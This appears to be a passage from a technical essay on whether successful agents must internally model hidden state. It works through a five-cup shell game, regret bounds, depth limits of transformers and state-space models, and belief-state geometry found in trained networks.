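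An SSM can't keep a complete copy of a long input. Suppose its hidden vectors contain 128 numbers of 16 bits each, or 2,048 bits in total. Recording one of ten possible swaps takes about 3.3 bits, so the vectors could store at most 616 arbitrary swaps. In longer games, some different histories must produce the same vectors. The agent can still succeed only if those histories require the same action, which for most of them means that the ball ends in the same place.

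The arrangement of the cups takes only seven bits to store, but to merge histories that lead to the same arrangement, the network has to compute the state as the swaps arrive. The memory theorem therefore requires much more of an SSM than of a transformer. A diagonal SSM such as Mamba can't meet this requirement at every sequence length, because it can't track five cups.

*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* found a similar contrast in trained agents. A transformer, an LSTM and LRU (a linear recurrent network with a diagonal transition matrix) each had to read a string of bits and then say whether the number of ones was even. In plots of the networks' internal vectors on strings of length 25, the vectors of the two recurrent networks formed groups that matched the true state. The transformer's vectors differed almost entirely by the latest symbol, and it seemed to process the history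 only when it reached the end marker. It also earned less reward than the recurrent networks.

### Betting on five cups

Suppose an agent watches someone swap five opaque cups, one of which hides a ball, and wins $1 if it then points to the right cup. The best policy always wins. The agent's network is always right for up to 100 swaps. After more than 100, it guesses and wins one time in five. (In trained networks, accuracy falls steeply past the cutoff, but not all at once.) The table also includes a version with a $1 bet after every swap.

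| Game | Best policy | Agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 swaps, one bet at the end | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| 1,000 swaps, one bet at the end | $1 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 50 swaps, a bet after each | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 1,000 swaps, a bet after each | $1,000 | $280 | $720 |

In the last row, the agent wins its first 100 bets and a fifth of the other 900.

The argument behind Yamin and colleagues' theorem shows what these figures imply for the agent's memory. Their hidden domain stays fixed during an episode, while the ball moves, so applying the argument here is an inference. If the agent points to the wrong cup with probability q wherever the ball is, q takes the place of both η₁ and η₂ in their bound:

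TV(memory if the ball is in 3, memory if the ball is in 5) ≥ 1 − 2q.

After 50 swaps, q is 0 and the distance must be 1, the maximum. After 1,000 swaps, q is 0.8 and the right-hand side is negative, so any distance satisfies the inequality.

The theorem therefore applies to the same network in one game but not in the other. It shows that successful agents have models, which doesn't imply that unsuccessful agents have none. An agent that plays at chance in the longer game may still have a model of it. It may have the right rule for every swap, and if it is a transformer, its input still contains all 1,000 swaps.

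*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* contains the published result closest to this argument. It turns any regular language into a decision problem in which the agent reads random symbols until an end marker appears, then accepts or rejects the string and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Suppose the language is NC1-complete, as the S5 problem is, and TC0 and NC1 differ. Then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is some length at which no log-precision transformer agent solves the problem.

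"Solving" here means finding the optimal policy, so an agent fails if it makes a single mistake, which is a much weaker condition than having large regret. In the paper's construction, the end marker can appear at any step. If it is as likely as each of the two ordinary symbols, fewer than one episode in 10^17 lasts beyond 100 symbols, and an agent that guessed from then on would lose practically nothing.

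Regret is large only if long episodes are common and most of them are hard. The average-case result from He and colleagues applies to such a game if every update is a uniformly random rearrangement and the agent bets on the whole arrangement. Under the stronger form of the conjecture, a fixed-depth agent's winnings must fall towards those of a guesser who knows only whether the rearrangement is even or odd. The contrapositive therefore combines three published results (the TC0 bound, the average-case bound and the memory theorem), but combining them is an inference.

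Discounting can hide the failure. With Yamin and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a reward after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. An agent that guesses at that point loses almost no discounted reward, so it counts as near-optimal. The theorem still doesn't require the agent's memory to contain the ball's position, because the theorem's bound includes the same discount factor.

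The theorem of Virgo and colleagues has no discounting, and its agent must stay in the good set forever. If pointing to the wrong cup takes the agent out of that set, an agent that starts guessing after 100 swaps isn't a good regulator in an endless game unless all its guesses are right.

### Belief states in trained networks

Researchers have also looked for hidden states inside networks trained on *hidden Markov processes*. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random and produces visible tokens, each with a probability that depends on the state. The best possible predictor has to maintain a belief state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) writes it as

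η_x = η_0 T_x / (η_0 T_x **1**),

where η_0 is the initial belief and T_x is the product of one matrix for each token seen so far. The vector **1** consists of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries above it and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. The beliefs for all possible histories form a set of points called the *belief geometry*. With three hidden states, for example, the points lie in a triangle.

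Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the next token of such a process represent these points linearly in their activations. A linear map can therefore recover the belief from the network's internal vectors, even though the network was trained only on tokens. *Transformers learn factored representations* describes the geometry as emerging during pretraining, and cites this work and a 2025 study by Piotrowski and colleagues.

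Piotrowski and colleagues examined how parallel attention distorts the Bayesian update. To see why it might, imagine a hidden light that starts out equally likely to be on or off and switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and a witness whose reports are right 80% of the time. After one report of "on", the probability that the light is on rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.74 once the light has had a chance to switch. A second report of "on" raises it to 0.92, and another chance to switch lowers it to 0.84.

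A single attention layer whose weights depend only on distance adds a separate contribution from each report. The older report alone would raise the probability of "on" from 0.5 to 0.692 by this point, and the newer one alone would raise it to 0.74. Adding both increases to 0.5 gives 0.932, which is too high because the second report should count for less when the first has already made "on" likely. After a third report, the sum would be 1.086, which can't be a probability, while the correct value would be 0.86. Later parts of the network have to correct such errors.

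More layers allow a more exact method. Before the division, each belief update is a matrix multiplication, so a network can combine updates in pairs and rescale once at the end. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a construction of this kind, in which a transformer estimates the updates from how often pairs and triples of tokens occur in its prompt. It then composes them with the same associative scan used for the cups, in a binary tree with depth proportional to log t for t tokens.

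A network might also predict well using only recent tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares language models with predictors that use only the last k tokens. In the light example, the effect of a report shrinks by a fifth at each step. After 20 steps, a report on its own would shift the probability by only about 0.003, so a predictor that used only the last 20 reports would compute almost exactly the right belief.

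This forgetting makes the experiments a poor test of the depth limit. A window of fixed size gives nearly the right belief about the light however long the sequence is, and a fixed number of layers can process such a window. In the shell game, by contrast, the first of 1,000 swaps can matter as much as the last. Mozer and colleagues likewise count Shai and Piotrowski's work among the solutions that depth-limited networks find for specific finite lengths. The experiments show that prediction alone can lead a network to represent beliefs about a hidden state, as one would expect from the theorems, but they don't show that it could do so for a world like the shell game.

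The theorems are also about agents that act, whereas the networks in these experiments only predict. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to agents that exchange information with one another. Each belief state then depends on a history of actions and perceptions, and the agents' beliefs are components of the whole system's belief state.

### Are real tasks short enough or easy enough?

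If real tasks never involve long sequences of hard updates, a fixed-depth agent could be near-optimal in all of them, and the theorems would apply to it without important exceptions. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* offers some support for this. It sorts existing test environments by difficulty. Most pure memory tasks require only retrieving a few past observations. In others, such as Memory Maze, the agent has to infer its position from its past moves, which is harder but still easier than an NC1-complete problem. The paper found no existing discrete environment with hidden states that was as hard as an NC1-complete problem.

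They also compared agents that controlled four simulated robots, including an ant and a cheetah. In one version the agents saw the full state, and in the other they saw only positions or only velocities. Scores here are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

| Average score | Transformer | LSTM | LRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state visible | 135 | 140 | 140 |
| Part of the state hidden | 39 | 75 | 88 |

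The transformer did about as well as the others when it could see the state, and much worse when it couldn't. The depth limit doesn't explain this gap, although the pattern is consistent with a weakness in tracking. An agent can estimate a velocity from two successive positions, and a change in position by adding up velocities, and neither needs many layers. LRU, which had the best average, can't track five cups at every length either, because its transition matrix is diagonal. The LSTM can, yet it scored below the transformer on three of the eight partly hidden tasks. The gap more likely comes from differences in how easily the networks learn.

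Some tasks outside these test environments are as hard as tracking the cups. Examples include playing chess when the player receives only the source and target squares of each move and never sees the board, and following a program that repeatedly swaps the values of its variables. The objection is stronger as a claim that such tasks are rare. If one shell game in a hundred lasted 1,000 swaps and the rest lasted 50, the agent in the example would lose only 0.8 cents per game on average.

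Whether such rare failures matter depends on how a theorem measures success. The theorems of Richens and Yamin require good performance on every goal or in every domain, so failure in a single hard case violates their conditions. This requirement may be stricter than necessary in practice, since Richens and colleagues recovered good models from agents that failed completely on some goals.

Real environments also let agents check the state again. If the agent could look under all the cups after every 100 swaps, it would never have to track more than 100 swaps at a time, and its regret would be zero in games of any length. A programmer who loses track of a variable can print it. An agent that can do the same needs only enough depth to track changes since its last look, provided it knows when to look and can find the result later.

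### The best policy for a given depth

The theorems of Richens, Cifuentes and Yamin compare the agent with the best possible policy, whatever computation that policy requires. One could instead compare the agent with the best policy that a network of the agent's depth and width could carry out. None of the three papers proves a version of the theorems with this comparison, but their proofs suggest what would happen.

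The proofs would still work for bets on the sticky door. The best policies are to walk back to the door and push or, for the blindfolded robot, to move at random. A fixed-depth network can do both, so the standard of comparison stays the same.

In the 1,000-swap game, the agent's regret depends on which policy it is compared with. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each domain separately, which here would mean a separate comparison for each final position of the ball. "Always point to position 3" is a very simple policy, and it is perfect whenever the ball ends in position 3. The best policy for each position would therefore still earn $1, and an agent playing at chance would still have a regret of $0.80.

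The alternative is to require a single policy for all positions. If no network of the given size can do better than chance at this length, the best one wins $0.20 on average. An agent that always points to position 3 wins just as much. Its regret is zero even though it ignores the swaps, so the revised theorem couldn't imply that it remembers anything about the ball.

In an intermediate case, every update is a uniformly random rearrangement and the agent bets on the final arrangement of all five cups. If the stronger conjecture holds, the best fixed-depth network can do little more on very long sequences than work out the arrangement's parity (whether it is even or odd) and then guess. An agent that ignored parity would win about half as often. So an agent that wins clearly more than half as often as the best network of its depth must use some information about parity, but it need not have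 any other information about the arrangement.

A theorem of this kind would show that an agent must represent the features of the state that a network of its depth can compute and that improve its choices. Applying it would require knowing how well the best network of a given size can do on sequences of a given length. The TC0 bound doesn't provide this, and nobody has proved, for example, that a 32-layer transformer can't follow 1,000 swaps.
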